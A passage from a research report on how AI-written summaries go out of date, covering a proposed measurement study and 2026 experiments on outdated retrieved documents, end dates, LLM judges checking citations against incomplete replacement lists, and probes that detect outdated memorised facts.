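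An AI-written summary can easily lose these limits. The statement "Anthropic judged the risk from its models as of 15 July 2026 to be low" will remain true, but if a model shortens it to "the risk from Anthropic's models is low", the claim also covers systems that nobody had assessed.

### A study that would measure the rate

Researchers could measure how fast AI-written text goes out of date with the methods they already use for medical reviews. They would have language models write several hundred summaries of questions in fields such as medicine, law, software and AI, and collect human-written summaries of the same questions from the same month. For each main claim, they would record the search date of the oldest source it depends on. They would check every claim at the start and set aside those already wrong or out of date, since these would inflate the rate.

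Every three months for two years, reviewers who don't know who wrote each claim would look for newer evidence and decide whether the claim is still the best-supported answer. An outdated claim would be dated from the day the new evidence appeared, not the day a reviewer found it. The researchers would keep their own copies so that deletions by publishers can't bias the result. Starting a new group of summaries every few months would let them separate the effect of a text's age from any general increase in how fast claims go out of date.

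The number of claims needed depends on how often they change. About 96 observed changes are enough to estimate a rate to within roughly 20%. The table assumes five claims per summary and adds 40% to the number of claims because those in the same summary tend to go out of date together.

| Rate per year | Claims needed | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,400 | 690 |
| 0.126 | 600 | 120 |
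| 0.56 | 200 | 40 |

A comparison of two groups of this size, one written by AI and one by people, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rate 50% higher in one of them. If the two rates matched after researchers adjusted for the age of the sources, publishers could apply the medical rates to AI-written medical text with some confidence. For text about AI, even 40 summaries would give a usable estimate within two years, although the rate might have changed by then.

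Labour is the main obstacle. The Spanish researchers spent about ten hours on each recommendation, and at that rate checking 600 claims once would take over 6,000 hours. Even if a language model cut the time spent on screening and matching by 80%, the total would still be almost 4,000 hours.

A retrospective version would give results sooner. Researchers could take an older model whose training ended before 2024, restrict its searches to documents from before that year, have it write summaries, and check them against today's evidence. The date filter has to be strict, because a single later document would make the summaries look more durable than they were. The older model would write worse summaries than a current one, but that matters less here, because the rate at which initially correct claims go out of date should depend mainly on the subject.

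## Whether an AI system can tell that its evidence has been replaced

The four views also differ on whether software can detect that a claim has gone out of date. Signals, continuous updating and live sources all depend on detecting that a document or a remembered fact no longer holds. Human experts do this well (in the RAND test they missed only one clearly outdated conclusion), but they are slow and expensive. If software could do it as reliably, publishers would need fixed review dates only as a backstop. If it can't, an assistant with a search tool may answer from a withdrawn guideline, and a fixed date at least means a person will eventually check.

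In 2026 researchers tested whether language models can detect outdated information in the documents they retrieve, in records of which document replaced which, and in their own memory.

### One outdated document

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which the accepted answer to a question had changed, with 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the policies of online platforms. An example of such a change in law is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies.

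For each question, the researchers had the current answer, the old answer and a short document supporting each. They first asked the model the question with no document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated document in the prompt, and counted the model as "poisoned" if its answer was no longer correct. The measure therefore leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway.

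In the mildest version, the prompt gave the document's year and no instruction to trust it. With this prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 30% of the medical questions it had previously answered correctly, and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so for 37%. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Developers often give such instructions because they want answers to come from their own documents.

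With that instruction, and with the document labelled "most current", the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and all four fields. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the lowest rate, in software, and the highest, in medicine. Without a document, an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine. It also overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

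The highest figures partly measure how well models follow instructions. When a model prefers a document to its own knowledge after being told to, the developer who wrote the instructions shares the blame. The 30% and 37% figures are better evidence of misplaced trust, but they come from two small models released in 2024.

Trusting the document is also usually the right policy. When given the up-to-date document instead, models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong from memory. Retrieval works because models accept text that contradicts what they learned in training, so an outdated page can also make them change a correct answer.

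Models sometimes follow a document that they label outdated or uncertain when asked separately. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the two small models, Llama and Qwen, whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain, given its date and the current date. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain and only one as superseded. When told to follow the document, Qwen failed to give the current answer on 36 of 49 questions whose document it had labelled uncertain, and Llama failed on 35 of 53 whose document it had labelled superseded. A system that asks a model to label its sources therefore needs a separate step that acts on the label.

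These rates help to estimate how often searching turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which determines when an assistant should rely on memory. Suppose 5% of searches return only an outdated document. At the rates for the two small models, searching would spoil 1.5% to 1.9% of correct answers under a neutral prompt and 3.3% to 3.8% with the instruction to follow the document. For claims that change at the Ottawa rate, the instruction would raise the age at which searching becomes worthwhile from about two months to about four. A developer can therefore make searching more useful by removing the instruction, or by limiting it to documents that a program has checked.

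### Publication dates and end dates

A date on the document might help a model recognize that the advice in it has been replaced. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources stated when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document twice, changing only the stated current date, which was before the change in one prompt and after it in the other. The model chose between the old answer and the new one, so it did not have to remember the new one. A model that used the dates properly would choose the old answer when the current date was before the change and the new answer when it was after.

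The table shows how many percentage points the share of old answers fell by between the earlier date and the later one. A perfect result is 100.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 14 | 94 | 100 |

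When the prompt gave only dates, even the large models rarely changed their answer. They almost always changed it when the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying. When the researchers swapped part of the large models' internal state between two prompts that differed only in the current date, most of the preference for one answer carried over. The components involved also contributed when the models compared two dates or two numbers, so the models probably simply compare an end date with today's date.

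The poor result with dates alone is understandable, because many old documents are still right and a model can't tell from two dates that the advice has changed unless it remembers the change. An end date supplies that information, but someone first has to detect the change and record the date, as the researchers had already done in these experiments.

The same problem limits systems that prefer newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one up-to-date and two outdated documents for each question. They ranked the documents by a score that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for wording that marked a document as replacing another. With correct dates, outdated documents overturned a smaller share of correct answers than they did under ranking by relevance alone. The reduction ranged from 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and the largest was from 64%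 to 54%, for Qwen on legal questions. Without dates, the gains were small and could have been due to chance. With wrong dates, the ranking never put the up-to-date document first.

The gain was probably small because the score scaled each document's year against the collection's full range of years. If the collection spans 40 years, a document that is five years newer gains only about 0.06 points, and a slightly better match in wording can outweigh that. In a simpler test, the researchers applied a recency rule to documents with correct dates, and it overturned no correct answers. But a recency rule can choose a new document that repeats old advice, such as a 2026 web article paraphrasing a 2019 guideline.

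End dates are easiest to supply in law. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of French tax provisions from an official database, each with the date it took effect and, where known, the date it ceased to apply. Article 219 of the tax code, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The successive versions have the same article number and are nearly identical, so a search by similarity of meaning can't reliably tell them apart without the dates.

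Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about the rules in force on a given date. On average, the models gave the right article and figure 3.0% of the time from memory, 2.7% when given only the current text of the law, and 98.3% when a system selected the version in force on that date. With that system, every model scored above 95%, including an open one with 27 billion parameters.

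The two low scores largely result from the test's design. The researchers dropped any question that a model had answered correctly from memory in four attempts, and all but one of the remaining questions had an answer that no longer appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, though the task was fairly easy because about 84% of the questions included the article's number and each needed a single figure as its answer. The date filter for German statutes raised scores on recent amendments to 83–87%, on questions that needed more legal reasoning.

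In both systems a program chose the version, so the model never had to reject an outdated one. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do that themselves. It used 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, where later orders amend earlier ones, to test nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the relevant documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered 92% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But 116 questions came with a confident statement of the wrong version, and no model answered more than 27.6% of these correctly, even with the official text in the same prompt.

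Some of those failures may have had other causes, because an answer with the wrong date scored zero even if it gave the right rule. But GPT-5.2 correctly answered 27% of the questions with the misleading statement, compared with 75% of a different set that asked which value was in force on a given date. Because the questions differed, the gap is only a rough measure of the harm the statement did. It still suggests that developers should remove replaced versions before the model reads anything, instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

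An end date is most useful on the outdated page itself. An assistant that finds the Scientific American article from August can see when it was published, but not that the proof came out in November. It could learn that the article is outdated from a note at the top of the page, such as "out of date since 20 November 2026". Copies on other sites won't have the note, and in medicine an editor would have to use the date of the trial that changed the conclusion.

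### Gaps in a record of replacements

Publishers can also keep a separate list of which document replaced which, and have a second language model, called a judge, check each answer's citations against it. Such lists are rarely complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examines what a judge does when the list omits a replacement that is evident from the documents.

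They used the numbered documents, known as RFCs, in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. The publisher's index records every replacement, so the researchers knew the right answers without having to judge them. RFC 6312, on moving mobile networks to a new internet protocol, came out in July 2011, for example, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later with the same title and abstract. They took 48 replacements and wrote four answers for each:

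- one citing the replaced document, which is the error the judge should catch
- one citing its replacement, which is correct
- one citing the replaced document for a date before the replacement, which is also correct
- one citing an older document that a newer one had updated without replacing, which is correct too

The judge received both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, without any sentences that mentioned the replacement. In some versions it also received the line from the list that gave the cited document's status. An error counted as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that another document had replaced the cited one.

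With a complete list, three judges caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. A program that looks up each citation in the list would have caught all 48 without a language model, so this result reveals little about the judges. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the list, so it marked the affected documents as "in force" even though they had been replaced. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

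| Judge | Texts only, no list | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete list than with no list. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from catching 23 errors to catching one. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The judge did not comment on most of the errors it missed, so someone reading its reports would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

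The line "no replacement recorded" was true but helped the judges little. Calling the list unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, returned three judges to, or close to, their results with the texts alone. Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, still caught at most 5 of the 13 errors it had caught from the texts alone. When judges could report a conflict between the list and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts earlier but had no way to report them.

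Trusting the list was reasonable because it also prevented false alarms. The next table shows how often each judge wrongly objected to the 48 older documents that newer ones had only updated.

| Judge | Texts only, no list | "In force" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
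| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For these documents the list was correct, so a judge that weighed it against the texts should have raised few alarms in any version. The warning seems to have made the three larger models rely on the texts instead of the list. It raised GPT-5.5's detection rate for deleted replacements by 58 percentage points and its false alarm rate on updated documents by 17. If a missed replacement and a false alarm are equally harmful, the warning does more good than harm as long as the collection has no more than 3.5 updated documents for each unrecorded replacement, or seven for Gemini. In safety guidance, a missed replacement is usually far more harmful than a false alarm, so the warning is worth including in most cases.

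A publisher can also withhold the list from the judge. A program looks up each citation, the judge reads only the texts, and an editor settles any disagreements. On Shah and colleagues' counts, this would have found 47 of the 48 errors with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. Giving the judges the list with a warning found 46 with Gemini, 47 with GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 29 with Gemma, so the separation helps Gemma, the weakest judge, most. The editor would also have had to dismiss six to nine false alarms about updated documents.

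The results from the texts alone may not hold in other fields, because the judges seem to have relied on how similar two documents looked. Each judge caught at least 29 of the 33 replacements with nearly the same title as the original. Of the 15 with a different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude seven and Gemma two. Every updated document the judges wrongly flagged also had nearly the same title as its update. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, and a large trial doesn't look like the review it overturns. The judges may also have remembered some replacements, since in a pilot Gemini gave the right reason for 11 of 24 errors from the citation alone.

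A judge can also achieve a high catch rate by objecting to almost anything old. In the same pilot, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 caught 42 of 48 errors from the texts, about as many as the leading models, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that correctly cited an old document for an earlier date. A publisher testing a judge should include such answers, which are easy to produce by changing the date in the question.

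The study covers only 36 distinct deleted replacements across the two random draws, and the judges saw abstracts instead of full documents. The researchers also deleted entries at random, whereas real lists tend to lack the most recent changes. A judge is least likely to remember those changes from training, so real gaps may do more harm than the random ones in the study.

How a system records missing information therefore matters. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a retrieval system that treats a fact as valid at all times if the source gives no dates. This default is practical because most text gives no dates, but in a list of replacements it would mark every document without a recorded replacement as current. The system also keeps replaced entries and labels them as replaced, so it can answer questions about the past. *STALE* (2026), a study of what AI agents remember about their users,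 has a separate status for cases where the old value is no longer safe to use but the new one is unknown. A list of replacements could use a similar status and show when someone last checked each entry. Nobody has tested whether judges respond to a check date, and the poor result for "no replacement recorded" suggests that mild wording is not enough.

### Signs of outdated memory inside a model

When a model answers from memory, there is no document whose date can be checked and no list to consult. The usual substitute is the model's confidence, which is assumed to be lower when an answer is outdated. This may be unreliable, because GPT-5.1 never declined to answer questions about amended German law, even though most of its answers were wrong.

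Elbadry and colleagues looked inside the model for a better sign of whether the answer to a question had changed after the model's training cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, with dated answers from the public database Wikidata. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

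As a model processes text, each of its layers turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small, separate program that reads this list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until facts that changed after the cutoff tend to get positive scores and the others negative ones. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising which facts had changed.

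AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models, while methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. About 31% of the outdated answers that dated from before the cutoff had higher confidence than the typical correct answer.

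The probe could have succeeded by using the year in the question, since a question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2012. Scores rose to between 0.94 and 0.98 when the researchers included questions about all years, so the year was a clue. The scores of 0.80 to 0.93 come only from questions about years after the cutoff, where the year is a much weaker clue.

A model can't contain news of a change that happened after its training, so the probe must be detecting something that tends to go with later change, perhaps how often a post changes hands. The researchers compared the probe with a formula that uses only a fact's history to calculate the chance that a remembered answer is out of date. The formula is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the fact's number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the time from the cutoff to the date in the question. On the 92%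 of questions about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula scored 0.71 and the probe 0.91. The probe therefore picks up more than a fact's record of change, but the study does not establish what else. It worked best on facts that people often mention with dates, scoring 0.95 on the most mentioned quarter and 0.78 on the least mentioned.

The researchers also simulated an assistant that could look up only 20% of its answers and had to choose which ones.

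| How the system chose the answers to check | Share of outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 24% |
| A probe trained to detect correct answers | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first part of the answer | 45% |
| How often the fact had changed before | 49% |
| The probe for outdated knowledge | 63% |

Uncertainty about the first part of the answer identified 45% of outdated facts, a surprising result for a measure that scored near chance in the main test. The simulation may have covered a different mix of questions, so the probe's advantage over confidence depends on how researchers measure it. The gain in final accuracy was also smaller than the table might suggest, because many wrong answers had other causes. After the checks, 76.5% of all answers were correct with the probe, 73.0% with first-part uncertainty and 71.7% with random choice.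 The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer, but real searches sometimes fail.

These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and every question had a name as its answer. The researchers extended the test to 18 kinds of fact, training the probe on 17 and testing it on the one left out. The average score was 0.82, so the signal carries over to some new subjects, but the researchers have not tried medical guidelines, laws or software. The method doesn't need an exact cutoff. When the researchers assumed they knew the cutoff only to within a year either way, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

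Access is the main obstacle for most publishers, because a probe needs the model's hidden states, and only the developer of a commercial model can read them. The formula based on past changes needs only a dated history of the fact, and it found 49% of the outdated facts. A publisher could use it to decide which claims from the model's memory to look up first.

The formula fails on facts that have never changed, because their past rate of change is zero. The status of the Riemann hypothesis was one such fact until November. These facts made up 8% of the questions, and on them the formula did no better than random choice. The probe detected 48% of the outdated facts in this group, only slightly more than the 44% detected using first-part uncertainty.
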